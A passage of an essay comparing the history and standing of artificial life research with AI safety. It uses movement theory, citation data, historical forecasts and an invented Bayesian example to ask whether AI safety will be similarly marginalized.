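# Does artificial life's fate predict AI safety's? Differences between two speculative research fields

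## The two fields and what became of artificial life

Artificial life, or ALife, is the study of life through building lifelike systems in software, robots or chemistry. AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems. The computer scientist Christopher Langton launched artificial life as a field in 1987, aiming to explain life in general. Nearly forty years later it has a journal and a conference but little standing in biology. AI safety also began with large claims, a few influential founders and a habit of publishing outside the established discipline, so it is natural to ask whether it will have the same fate. But it has what artificial life has mostly lacked: companies that employ its researchers, philanthropists devoted to it, governments that ask for its advice, and AI models in public use on which to test its ideas.

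Both started as speculative research fields, meaning fields that form around something that does not yet exist or that nobody has shown to be possible. For artificial life the missing object was an organism made from non-living parts. For AI safety it was a machine more capable than the people in charge of it. There are respectable fields in the same position. Exobiology, the study of life beyond Earth, has no specimens either, and yet the search for them has already consumed billions of dollars, according to Scientific American's *Life Evolves. Can Attempts to Create ‘Artificial Life’ Evolve, Too?*

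### Life as it could be

Biologists have only one kind of life to study, the kind on Earth, so they cannot easily tell which of its features all life must have and which are accidents of its history. All known organisms use DNA, for instance, but that does not mean life requires it. Finding life elsewhere would give biologists a second example. Artificial life researchers try to make one themselves.

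In September 1987 Langton held a workshop at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico for people already working on artificial life. Some of the work dated from around 1950, when the mathematician John von Neumann designed a pattern on a grid of cells that could copy itself. Steen Rasmussen, a physicist who attended, told Scientific American that the workshop had felt like "coming home". In the proceedings Langton defined the new subject as the study of "life as it could be", in contrast to biology's "life as we know it to be". *What Is Artificial Life Today, and Where Should It Go?* (Dorin and Stepney, 2024) quotes his aim from those proceedings, "a truly general theoretical biology" able to make universal statements about life wherever it occurs and whatever it is made of.

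The plan rested on the philosophical assumption that a thing is alive because of how its parts are organised, not what they are made of. *The past, present, and future of artificial life* (Aguilar, Santamaría-Bonfil and colleagues, 2014) connects this idea to cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and communication in animals and machines. If the assumption is right, a computer program with the right organisation would really be alive, a position called strong artificial life. Defenders of the weak position reply that simulating life does not create it, just as simulating water does not make a computer wet. In *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, Stepney (2025) wrote that "the argument still rages", then assumed for the sake of her survey that life inside a computer is possible.

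Artificial life has three branches. The "soft" branch consists of simulations, such as populations of computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. Researchers in the "hard" branch build autonomous robots, and those in the "wet" branch use chemistry to try to assemble or re-engineer cells. Most of the research is soft, but the wet branch is closest to ordinary biology and usually earns the most respect from other scientists.

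The field grew quickly at first. Langton became founding editor of the journal *Artificial Life*, first published in the winter of 1993/94. The complexity scientist Hiroki Sayama searched Google's scanned books for the phrase "artificial life" and found that its frequency jumped from 1986, peaked in 1997 and then levelled off. In 2000 a group of leading researchers listed 14 open problems to guide the work. About two years later a blog post titled *The death of artificial life* looked back at a 1992 book on the subject and said that the field "seems to have returned to the margins" and that its bolder ideas were retreating to philosophy.

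Artificial life continued after it was declared dead. Its journal reached its 30th volume in 2024, long after Langton had left the field, and in August 2026 researchers met in Waterloo, Ontario, for the 27th conference.

### Four meanings of "fate"

Whether this history counts as a failure depends on what we mean by a field's fate. We could mean whether its institutions survive, what standing it has in the discipline it addresses, whether other people use its ideas, or whether it achieves its founding aim. Artificial life has done much better on some of these measures than on others.

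Artificial life's institutions are in decent health. MIT Press publishes the proceedings of the Waterloo meeting, *ALIFE 2026* (Nehaniv, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). The organisers of the previous conference, ALIFE 2025 in Kyoto, told prospective exhibitors that they would meet more than 400 researchers, a sales pitch that indicates the conference's scale but is not an attendance count. The field's journal, *Artificial Life*, is a quarterly that publishes about 23 articles a year, according to the journal index X-MOL. Lana Sinapayen, a member of the community, described it in The Gradient (2019) as "small but stable", and it has remained so.

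Artificial life is a clear case of marginalization in biology. A field is marginalized when it loses, or fails to gain, standing and resources among the disciplines it addresses, even if it survives. Luis Rocha, who teaches artificial life and has published in its journal, writes in his lecture notes for Binghamton University's *Evolutionary Systems and Biologically Inspired Computing* (2023, last revised March 2024) that the impact factors of the key journals in artificial life and biology differ by an order of magnitude. (An impact factor is the average number of citations in a year to a journal's articles from the previous two years.) X-MOL lists the impact factor of *Artificial Life* as 1.6 for 2023; it was 0.667 for 2020. A figure that more than doubles in three years should not carry much weight by itself, but a change of that size would not close a tenfold gap.

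Rocha's comparison is with biology's leading journals, but *Artificial Life* ranks 169th of 721 journals in ecology, evolution and behaviour on CiteScore, a similar citation average. That puts it ahead of about three quarters of them. Citation averages also don't show who is citing the journal, and computer scientists could account for a good part of the total.

Rocha's other evidence seems softer to readers who prefer metrics, but it bears more directly on what biologists think. He looked through the papers at recent artificial life conferences and judged that most used biological concepts that had hardly changed since the field began. Meanwhile, biologists kept finding strange things in real organisms, such as bacterial DNA in the genome of a fly and viral remains that make up about 8% of human DNA. He asks what researchers can do with artificial organisms that they can't do with real bacteria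 as biotechnologists gain control over living cells. He allows for exceptions, chiefly in the study of behaviour and cognition, where evolved robots have had some influence.

Artificial life's standing is not much higher among computer scientists. ICORE, a ranking of computing conferences whose top grade is A*, gives the Waterloo conference a C, according to the publication page for *Transformational Novelty with an Automata Meta-Chemistry* (Adams, Blanco and colleagues, 2026). A workshop at ALIFE 2025 in Kyoto, *Societal Outreach Initiatives for Artificial Life*, addressed whether the field has a "marketing problem", since its impact remains "largely confined to academic circles".

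The record on uptake is better, but much harder to measure. Aguilar and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that biologists commonly used computer models that would have counted as artificial life twenty years earlier. They thought the field's successes would probably lead to its absorption into the mainstream study of life. On that view, a field can fade because it succeeded. But today's biology could resemble earlier artificial life without having come from it. Alan Turing published equations for how patterns form in a growing embryo in 1952, and Stuart Kauffman modelled networks of genes in 1969, both well before Langton's workshop.

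The same problem affects the best-known example, genetic algorithms, which are programs that solve a problem by mutating candidate solutions and keeping the best. Sinapayen credits them to artificial life, but her evidence is John Holland's 1975 book, which appeared twelve years before the field existed. Kenneth Stanley, a respected member of the community, is a stronger example. His method for evolving neural networks won the artificial life society's prize for the outstanding paper of the decade in 2017, and he was running Uber's AI laboratory when she wrote. *Origins of life*, a 2025 overview, includes a passage on artificial life, which is a small, recent sign of uptake among biologists. For life inside computers, though, it relies on Stepney's article, which appeared in the same collection.

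The field's founding aim was to make life from non-living starting points. In October 2025 Stepney, one of the journal's editors, wrote that there were as yet no credible examples of such life, and so "no actual subject matter to study". By her definition, something is fully alive only if it continually produces and maintains itself, acts on its surroundings in pursuit of its own goals, and keeps adapting without running out of novelty. No virtual system meets all three requirements, although she sees real progress on the separate mechanisms and is willing to call some systems partially alive. All 14 problems from 2000 were still open when Aguilar and colleagues reviewed them in 2014.

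Part of the difficulty is that researchers have no agreed definition of life. One biologist collected 123 definitions, many of them in conflict, so people can dispute whether any candidate qualifies. In the 2010s the geneticist Craig Venter's team put synthetic genomes into emptied-out bacteria, and the resulting cells reproduced. The philosopher Carol Cleland told Scientific American that such work is like swapping some of a car's metal parts for plastic ones and calling the result an alternative car. The physicist Stuart Bartlett argues that the chemical mixtures he simulates are minimally alive by his own working definition. They learn and replicate, but every copy is the same, so they cannot evolve. Arguably, nobody has made artificial life, and researchers would disagree about whether a successful attempt counted.

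### AI safety

People speculated about dangerous machines before any institution existed to study them. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough". In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge added that human extinction was a possible result. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, date the start of formal work to 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was independent of any university. Its staff first aimed to build a safe superintelligence, and later turned to the dangers of anyone building one. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012.

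The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. This gave AI safety a place in a university, but under a philosopher rather than computer scientists, and much of the discussion took place in online communities. The field's position changed as neural networks began to work far better from 2012, giving researchers real systems to experiment on, and as Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* won praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk and drew in recruits and money. AI companies also took up safety research, and by 2021 researchers from UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI were writing papers on it together. Researchers also built test environments in which an algorithm could visibly fail. One of these, SafeLife, uses rules from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, which had become a standard example of soft artificial life.

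Acceptance was not automatic. Sociologists use the term boundary work for scientists' efforts to mark some work as science and exclude other work. The astronomer Martin Rees did this in his book *Our Final Century*, where he placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming technological singularity to belief in the Rapture. Burden and colleagues think his scepticism was reasonable at the time, since the ideas lacked both a formal framework and supporting observations. Rees later co-edited the volume on global risk that includes their chapter, which suggests that the boundary had moved, at least for him.

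In 2023 Burden and colleagues wrote that "only hundreds" of people were working on AI existential safety, by which they mean preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. An artificial life conference could draw about that many people. The 2023 figure is almost certainly too low for 2026, but a better one depends on whom to count. For example, testing a company's chatbot for racist output is safety work by some definitions but not others.

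Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) set out the dispute in *What Is AI Safety?* and defend the Safety Conception: a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. By that test, studies of biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy belong as fully as studies of runaway superintelligence. Many AI safety researchers would accept this definition if asked. But the two philosophers argue that, in practice, researchers use the name more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems, and treat bias or privacy as marginal. Their evidence is mostly how organisations describe themselves. For example, the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, says the main reason it was created is that powerful misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced.

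They also reject narrowing AI safety to a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of finding hazards in engineered systems and estimating how likely they are. That definition would keep much of the current technical work but exclude Bostrom's arguments and most proposals about governance.

The dispute matters because a field's borders affect what its members read, whom they work with and whom officials treat as an expert. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the broad conception would lead to less harm overall, because people would judge projects on their merits and not by which camp they came from. They answer the obvious objection, that this conception includes everything, by noting that it excludes, for instance, work on who may legitimately hold power over AI and work on justice for people whom a system has already harmed. That seems right, but their argument is about how people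 should use the name, and it doesn't contradict their description of how people do use it.

The comparison with artificial life depends on the narrower usage of "AI safety." The broader usage covers problems such as biased hiring programs, which clearly can exist, so much of AI safety in that sense was never speculative. The community that seems to resemble artificial life began with a concern about catastrophic risk. It includes most people who work on alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

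Researchers in both fields have described their subject as pre-paradigmatic, a term from the historian Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences mature. It means that a field's members do not yet share a set of problems or standards for judging a solution. "ALife is preparadigmatic", the physicist Sara Imari Walker told Scientific American, and researchers commonly say the same of alignment. Alignment researchers disagree even about method. At the time of Burden and colleagues' survey, some groups were training AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, and others were tracing the computations inside neural networks. Yudkowsky's institute had doubts about the whole approach and wanted a mathematical theory of agents first.

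People who use the label generally mean it kindly, to say that the field is young, but Walker was speaking thirty-six years after the Los Alamos workshop.

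## How one field's fate can be evidence about another's

Two young fields can have a lot in common and still turn out differently. Artificial life's history is evidence about AI safety only if the traits they share are the ones that held artificial life back, and only if AI safety has nothing that makes up for them. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Artificial life had certain traits early on, such as large claims, a few influential founders and publication outside the established discipline.
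2. Those traits caused its marginalization.
3. AI safety has the same traits.
4. Nothing else about AI safety offsets them.

The conclusion is that AI safety will probably end up at the margins too.

No published work seems to compare the two fields' fates directly, so anyone making this argument has to assemble it from work on each. The fields have had some contact. Emily Dardaman's *Controlling creations* (2023), a diary of that year's artificial life conference in Japan, profiles two attendees from AI safety. She writes in it that it was time for artificial life researchers to work on how to align what they create.

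The argument depends mostly on its claim about causes. If we had good records of two hundred speculative fields, we could do without that claim and count how many fields with these traits had faded. With only one field, we need some reason to think that artificial life's large claims affected its fate, and that incidental facts, such as holding its first meeting in New Mexico, did not.

The differences between the two fields bear on different premises. Company jobs, philanthropic money and governments' requests for advice are possible offsets, so they count against the claim that AI safety has none. The jobs and money might also count against the causal claim. Rocha notes that biologists have far more funding and a far larger community than artificial life researchers. If a shortage of money held artificial life back, its founders' large claims may have done it little harm, and AI safety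 could make similar claims without the same result. Deployed models, meaning AI models that the public or customers use, count against the claim that the fields have the same traits, because many AI safety researchers no longer study something hypothetical.

Some artificial life researchers would reject the premise that their field has failed. Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues (2023) wrote that it "has flourished as an environment for researchers with different backgrounds". They are judging their own field, however, and a field can serve its members well even if biologists take little notice of it.

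### A theory of intellectual movements

A general account of why some new fields become established and others don't would help us judge the causal claim. The sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) propose one in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, treating new fields and schools of thought much as other sociologists treat protest movements. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. The resistance is essential, since people whose ideas meet no opposition don't need a movement. Movements also need organisation, and they eventually end, either because they fail or because their ideas become ordinary. Artificial life and AI safety both fit the definition.

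Frickel explained the thinking behind the theory in an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Muehlhauser's *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014). He thinks that new ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances, and that good ideas are necessary but not enough. He considers many scientists' belief that the best new ideas win largely mistaken. The theory consists of four propositions about what helps, each of which holds only if other things are equal.

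The first proposition is that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals have complaints about the dominant ideas of their day. Breaking with the mainstream is risky, and senior people are best able to take that risk. Artificial life gets a middling score. The biochemist Stuart Kauffman was among its founders, but Scientific American describes the people who gathered under Langton's label as "scientific misfits and vagabonds". AI safety would have scored low in 2000, when its only institution was outside academia, and much higher once it had supporters at Oxford and Berkeley. But since the proposition is about how movements begin, and both of these did begin, it is little help in predicting what happens to them afterwards.

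Resources matter more for that. Frickel and Gross propose that movements are more likely to succeed when they have access to jobs, prestige and organisations such as university departments. *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on their article, identifies money and opportunities to publish as the two fundamental resources. Artificial life has had its own journal since 1993 but never much money. AI safety has much more money, but many of its jobs are at companies, and on this theory a movement's members eventually need secure academic posts. A company can pay researchers well without giving them any standing among professors or any graduate students to train.

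The theory also predicts more success for movements with good places to recruit, such as laboratories, conferences and departments where members have sustained contact with potential converts. Artificial life had these, but mostly in computer science rather than biology, the discipline its researchers wanted to change. *The View from Elsewhere*, by Wheeler, Bullock and colleagues, reports on a workshop that artificial life researchers held in Prague in September 2001 to discuss how other fields saw them. One speaker, Ezequiel Di Paolo, observed that the overwhelming majority of people in artificial life had a background in or affiliation with computer science. AI safety recruits inside machine learning, the discipline its members want to influence, and even inside the companies that dominate it. One of the people Dardaman profiled at the artificial life conference ran a fellowship programme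 for newcomers to research on intelligence in biological and artificial systems.

The last proposition, about framing, is that a movement's success depends on whether its members present their ideas in ways that resonate with what people in the target field already care about. Artificial life did this badly. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whom Wheeler and colleagues quote, asked why anyone should suppose that "biology needs a definition of life". Mark Bedau, a philosopher at the workshop, replied that the goal was to explain why the hallmarks of life occur together, and that a partnership with artificial life could lead a discipline to ask new questions. He may have been right about the science, but it is hard to interest people in new questions when they are busy with their own. Linguists were no more receptive. Jason Noble looked through introductory courses and textbooks in linguistics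 and found no sign of artificial life's simulations of how communication evolves. The simulations showed how a shared link between signals and meanings could arise, but most linguists took that link for granted.

AI safety's score on framing depends on which of its messages we look at. Machine learning researchers would have to take on a new worry to heed a warning about superintelligence, whereas developers already wonder why a model does things they tried to train out of it.

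So AI safety is ahead on money and recruitment and somewhat ahead on framing. How reassuring this is depends on how far we trust the theory. Muehlhauser, summarising the four propositions for Frickel, called them "merely a starting point", because they seemed promising given existing case studies but did not come from a comprehensive analysis of movements. Frickel did not dispute this, and said that as a practical recipe the theory was "still under development". *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, an essay on the theory, argues that it is a set of generalisations about conditions that help or hinder a movement, with little on how particular institutions and funders produced particular outcomes. We can therefore say that AI safety has more of the conditions that help a movement, but not how much more likely they make it to succeed.

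The propositions also deliberately leave out whether a movement's ideas are true, because Frickel and Gross follow a school of sociology that explains the acceptance of ideas by social processes and not by their truth. That may be a reasonable division of labour for most fields, but it is a larger omission for a speculative field, whose subject can turn out to be impossible or out of reach even when the field has money, recruits and a good message.

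### Why did artificial life fade?

The forecast for AI safety changes with the answer, and there are at least three plausible ones.

Perhaps nobody could test artificial life's claims. Rocha argues that a science of "life as it could be" rests on what scientists think life is rather than on what experiments show. In his example from genetics, the physicist Erwin Schrödinger reasoned that the hereditary molecule must both store information and drive chemical reactions, so his followers looked for it among the proteins, which are chemically active. Experiments eventually pointed to DNA, which is so inert that it had seemed unfit for the job. A computer model built on Schrödinger's assumption would have run without revealing the mistake.

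Kauffman now goes further and says that artificial life is incompatible with the scientific method, because nobody can predict what evolution will do with a given feature. That seems too strong. Biologists regularly test claims about evolution without predicting its course, for instance by measuring how often useful mutations arise in bacteria. It is easier to defend the milder complaint that researchers had no agreed standard for telling a good artificial organism from a bad one.

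If this is why artificial life faded, AI safety's prospects are good for claims that researchers can check on today's models and much worse for claims about machines far beyond them. A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *Is AI alignment a pseudoscience?* accepted this and was not troubled by it. The contributor wrote that "the field is irrelevant" by the time there is experimental data on how a superintelligence behaves, so alignment should be seen as a crash programme rather than a science. That could be a sound reason to do the work, but it would do little to persuade scientists who expect evidence. The field might split, with the testable part joining mainstream computer science and the rest ending up where artificial life is now.

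Another explanation is that artificial life researchers alienated biologists. At the Prague workshop, Philip Husbands recalled that some biologists had seen them as "meddlers" who turned up with laptops and naive enthusiasm to solve biology's deepest problems before moving on. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) found that hostility between a young field and its scientific neighbours had plausibly stunted the growth of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. But the evidence of real hostility in the case of artificial life is thin. Husbands was describing how only some biologists had seen the field a few years earlier, and the linguists in Noble's account were working on something else and weren't offended by artificial life.

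If this explanation is right, AI safety's relationship with academic researchers is worth watching, and it has not always been close. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and suggests that they may have lost some of academia's strengths by doing so. But academics' goodwill matters less to a field that has other employers. When biologists lost interest in artificial life, its researchers had almost nobody else to turn to. AI safety would face a comparable danger if it fell out with AI companies.

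Or the aim may have been too hard. In Tierra, a well-known early program in soft artificial life, and in its successors, the novelty and complexity of the digital organisms eventually levelled off. The essay *Artificial Life, Artificial Intelligence* argues that this happened because the simulated worlds were too simple to go on rewarding the clever strategies that evolution kept producing. If that is right, no amount of tact or money in the 1990s would have produced a living program, although money might have kept more people trying.

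This explanation has the most surprising consequence for AI safety, which is that demand for work on alignment could well go up if the problem turns out to be too hard. The field's founding problem, making a machine more capable than people do what they intend, could easily be as hard as making life. But artificial life researchers had to build the object they wanted to study, and when they couldn't, nobody else had any reason to care. Companies are building the AI systems that safety researchers study, whether or not those researchers succeed. Particular research programmes would still lose credit if alignment proved too hard, and people might shift their effort from aligning AI systems to restricting them.

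The three explanations are compatible, and each could have led to the next. Researchers who cannot build what they study have little to test, so biologists have little reason to read their papers. In that case, difficulty would be the root cause. Of the three, difficulty also applies most clearly to AI safety, but its effects there would probably differ the most.

### When two advantages are really one

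AI safety has several advantages that artificial life lacked. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, helps show when it is a mistake to count each advantage as a new reason for confidence. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose we put AI safety's chance of marginalization at 70%, based only on what it shares with artificial life. Of 100 such fields, 70 would be marginalized and 30 would survive with their standing intact. Suppose also that 80% of the surviving fields had steady funding from companies, but only 20% of the marginalized ones did. Then 24 surviving fields and 14 marginalized ones had company funding. AI safety has company funding too, so it belongs with these 38, and its chance of marginalization falls to 14 in 38, or about 37%.

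Now add deployed models, and suppose that having such a system to test ideas on is equally strong evidence, with 80% of survivors and 20% of marginalized fields having one. If this trait is independent of company money, 80% of the 24 survivors and 20% of the 14 marginalized fields also have it. That leaves 19.2 and 2.8, and the chance of marginalization drops to about 13%. But if the fields with company money are exactly the fields with a system to test ideas on, the second trait picks out the same 38 fields, and the chance stays at 37%.

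The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of marginalization start at 7 to 3. Each independent trait of this strength divides them by four, so one trait makes them 7 to 12 and two make them 7 to 48. A trait that only repeats an earlier one doesn't change them.

Two traits are independent here if, among fields that met the same fate, having one doesn't make the other more likely. Company money and deployed models aren't independent, because both follow from AI's commercial success. Companies release models because people will pay for them, and the same revenue, or the hope of it, pays for safety teams. The overlap isn't perfect, since a company can sell a model and spend nothing on safety. So we might suppose that, among fields with company money, 90% of survivors and 60% of marginalized fields also have something to test. The second trait then lowers the chance from 37% to 28%,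 which is still well above 13%.

Because the two advantages share a cause, they could also weaken together. If the AI business shrank, companies would probably cut safety jobs and release fewer new models to study. Philanthropic money is a somewhat separate advantage, because donors were supporting AI safety when there was little commercial AI. Government interest is harder to classify, because officials have several reasons to worry about AI but would surely ask fewer questions about a technology that nobody used.

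Artificial life has also begun to benefit from AI's commercial success. The AI company Sakana AI sponsored ALIFE 2025, and its chief executive, David Ha, advised the organisers. One sponsorship is small compared with a salaried safety team, but it means that both fields receive some industry support and differ in how much.

Similarities need the same care, because they may not be independent. AI safety and artificial life share large claims, dominant founders and publication outside the established discipline. All three traits could exist because outsiders started both fields. Outsiders need a bold claim to get attention, depend on whoever first made it, and have trouble getting into the usual journals. A starting estimate of 70% reached by counting the three traits separately is too high.

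### Choosing the comparison

Forecasters usually take the starting figure from a reference class, the set of past cases used to predict a new one. The choice of class can matter as much as any later evidence. With the same invented trait, a forecaster who starts at 90% ends at about 69%, and one who starts at 30% ends at about 10%.

Muehlhauser made this choice carefully in his 2017 study, written for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted lessons on helping young fields grow. He selected cases largely by how closely they resembled AI risk research as his colleagues saw it in mid-2016, and by whether good historical sources existed. His cases included successes such as bioethics, and he concluded that the obvious methods of building a field, like paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work.

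Those are sensible ways to find lessons, but they would not give a reliable failure rate, because people tend not to write histories of efforts that ended after two workshops.

Other writers choose a more favorable reference class. *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry* compares alignment with fields that began as disreputable speculation and later became established. The essay rightly says that eccentric people and a lack of early results don't doom a field. It also offers as evidence a method for getting an AI system to behave as intended without humans having to evaluate what it is doing. But the comparison relies on knowing that chemistry succeeded, which someone judging alchemy in 1600 could not have known.

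Memory distorts the sample in both directions. Colourful failures like cryonics are easy to recall, which makes speculative fields look likely to fail. Successful fields stop looking speculative, so we forget to count them, and fields that other disciplines absorb lose their names. It is hard to say whether the typical list is too pessimistic or too optimistic.

Frickel and Gross took some care over this by drawing on both successful and failed movements, but they did not have a proper count. In the 2014 interview, Frickel said he was still working out how to identify movements systematically across disciplines and over long periods. He suspected that they come in waves, as protests do, with clusters of new social sciences in the 1930s and again in the 1970s. If so, fields from the same wave may succeed or fail together, and ten of them would provide less evidence than ten independent cases.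 He also warned that a detailed study of one case cannot by itself produce general knowledge, which is a weakness of any argument from artificial life alone.

### McCormack's bet

Jon McCormack, an artificial life researcher who works on computer-generated art at Monash University in Australia, made this kind of forecast about his own field. It appears in a short essay that he put on his website in October 2001 and last changed in March 2002. His "bet" was that artificial life, like cybernetics, would "become diminished over the next 10 years". Those ten years ended in 2011 or early 2012, so the forecast can now be checked.

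McCormack gave two reasons. The first was that artificial life had attracted too many groups with different agendas, from theoretical biologists to artists and game designers, and each became less relevant to the others as it went deeper into its own work. The second was that the field had run out of new ideas. Most papers fell into four categories, such as genetic algorithms and simulated creatures in simulated environments, and almost all of the main ideas in these areas dated from the 1950s. McCormack saw no sign that machines were getting closer to being alive, as Langton had said they would within fifty years. By McCormack's count, Langton's prediction had 38 years left, so it isn't due until about 2040.

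Cybernetics was an obvious comparison, and the Prague workshop had devoted a session to it a month before McCormack first posted his essay. Di Paolo warned there that artificial life was repeating a mistake of cybernetics by treating its models as things to study for their own sake, when other scientists saw models as tools for understanding something else. But he also listed differences between the two fields. Cybernetics had given other fields concepts, whereas artificial life was more likely to give them methods. Artificial life had vastly more computing power. Cybernetics had brought together people with very different training, while artificial life was mostly computer scientists. His list didn't settle whether artificial life would share cybernetics' fate, partly because the last difference counted against artificial life.

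McCormack never said how to measure "diminished", so whether he was right depends on what we look at. He was wrong about artificial life's institutions. Use of the phrase "artificial life" in books had levelled off after its 1997 peak, and the conference was still running when the ten years were up. Volunteers have since published the 22nd issue of the ALife Newsletter (2025), in which the organisers of the 2026 conference announced plans to hold it jointly with one on applied mathematics. His prediction is hard to judge for the field's standing among biologists, because a contemporary had already placed artificial life at the margins in about 2002 and it had little room to fall. It has had small successes since, such as Stepney's 2025 survey, which appeared in a biology journal of the Royal Society. McCormack did better on the science, since none of the central problems were solved within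 his ten years.

Di Paolo's choice of precedent is also a problem, because cybernetics fared fairly well for a field that declined. He described it as short-lived as a movement, but he credited it with contributions to control theory and named AI and cognitive science as its offspring. Harvey (2024), writing in *Artificial Life*, argues that the tradition of cybernetics and artificial life made possible the advances in deep learning behind today's AI.

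The same sort of reasoning would once have counted against AI itself. In 2014 Aguilar and colleagues noted that mentions of artificial intelligence in books had peaked around 1988 and declined since. They expected artificial life to take its place as "the most important synthetic discipline of cognitive science".

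## Large claims and the founders who made them

Forecasts as bold as that one help a young field attract people, because anyone who joins gives up some standing in an older discipline, and a modest promise rarely makes up for the loss. Thomas Ray, for example, was a tropical ecologist at the University of Delaware whose colleagues had already voted against giving him tenure. When he told a graduate seminar that he wanted to run evolution inside a computer, the audience more or less laughed at him. Then he came across the proceedings of the Los Alamos workshop, was thrilled, and arranged to visit Langton's group in New Mexico. He neglected the tropical ecology he had a grant to study and worked on what became Tierra.

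AI safety has recruited in a similar way. Transformer reports that many of the field's most prominent researchers say they decided to join because of Yudkowsky's writings, which include a very long work of Harry Potter fan fiction.

A large claim also gives journalists something to report and donors a reason to fund a subject that has no results yet. But outsiders later judge the field by whether the claim came true, however much useful work its members have done. An article in Times Higher Education treated artificial life this way. It criticized the "hubristic claims" of people who believed in the strong version and quoted a forecast by Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin as one of the most provocative.

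### Programs as living things

Langton made large claims from the start. In an introductory essay from the 1990s, he wrote that technology had brought people to "the verge of creating 'living' artifacts". *Perpetual Novelty*, an early report on the movement, quotes his claim that artificial life "is real life in an artificial medium."

Ray thought he had already made living things in Tierra, a block of computer memory containing short programs that copy themselves. The programs compete for memory and processor time, so those that use both efficiently leave more copies, and random changes supply new variants for selection to act on. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Synthetic Biology*, published in the first issue of the field's journal, Ray wrote that such organisms were "not models of life, but independent instances of life".

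The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich did fieldwork among artificial life researchers at the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems that became the field's main home. His *What Was Life?* (2011) reports that many of them claimed to be synthesising life and not just simulating it. It also describes a 1994 conference at MIT where Karl Sims showed a video of creatures built from simple blocks, whose bodies and behaviour had evolved in a simulated world with its own gravity and fluids. The audience laughed as the creatures failed at their tasks. Helmreich laughed too, but he thought that the images had won people over, and that the same program shown as lines of code would not have. Such a video is an excellent way to attract students, but it gives a biologist very little to measure.

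Some people in the field never accepted the claim. Penny, who built his own computational systems, writes that he did not think their behaviour amounted to life, and recalls the question as a key debate of the 1990s. Langton was more careful than his slogans suggest. He wrote that if people ever bring life to computers, it will not be because life "is" a computation, and he expected researchers to learn more about computation from studying life than the reverse.

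The literary critic Katherine Hayles argues that artificial life researchers told a story about their field to win it a place within theoretical biology, and that the story soon grew into a much larger one about the future of evolution on Earth. That seems a fair description of Farmer and Belin's paper.

### Farmer and Belin's forecast

Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Belin, a lawyer, wrote *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* for a symposium marking the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's 60th birthday. Gell-Mann had asked the speakers where present efforts would lead in fifty to a hundred years. Farmer and Belin (1990) answered that a new class of organisms would probably emerge within that time. People would design the first ones, but the organisms would then reproduce and evolve by themselves, and would be alive "under any reasonable definition of the word". Farmer and Belin called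 the arrival of these organisms the most significant event since the appearance of human beings.

Their claim included dates and some arithmetic, which is unusual for a founding claim. Computing power had been growing about a thousandfold every twenty years. They estimated that the brain has 10 billion neurons, each handling 100 bits per second, for a total of a trillion bits per second, and they expected computers to match that by about 2025. They noted that even if this estimate was 1,000 times too low, the date would slip by only twenty years.

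Farmer and Belin's predictions about hardware held up well. Ordinary graphics chips now far exceed a trillion operations per second. They also thought it quite possible that biologists would sequence the whole human genome by 2000, and a working draft appeared that year.

They said they were less sure about software. Living programs would need to learn from experience, write other programs and pursue goals in environments that nobody had fully specified. They thought artificial life "should fully emerge" by the middle of the 21st century if this required only a few conceptual breakthroughs, but could take much longer if it required a long series of small discoveries. Today's AI agents do much of what is on that list, but they came out of AI research and commercial investment, and hardly anybody calls them alive.

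The main forecast covers 2040 to 2090, so, like Langton's, it isn't due yet. Artificial life lost its chance to persuade biologists long before its central forecasts came due, so a missed deadline cannot be the reason. Biologists more likely compared the claim with what they could see on the screen. Farmer and Belin made that comparison themselves when they asked whether the programs of their day were alive. They answered "probably no", with two possible exceptions, neither of which had evolved beyond a fairly simple level.

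Much of the paper is a warning that closely resembles what AI safety researchers would say later. Farmer and Belin thought that economic incentives made artificial life unavoidable, whether or not scientists studied it, and that its effects could be larger than those of nuclear weapons. They most feared military uses, because once armies had self-reproducing war machines, it might be impossible to dismantle them even if everyone agreed to try. They called for action "now" and hoped for treaties before armies had such machines.

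But they didn't think being surpassed would necessarily be a disaster. Humanity might be the first species to create its own successor, and they hoped for "glorious, enlightened creatures" wiser than people. They called it "shallow anthropocentrism" to shun artificial life without deeper thought. They also admitted that they were being deliberately provocative and might be wrong.

Three decades later, *Robot Evolution* (2021) took up part of the warning. It argues that evolving robots could do serious harm even if they were no more intelligent than animals, since ants and wasps accomplish a lot by cooperating.

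### The claim that AI could kill everyone

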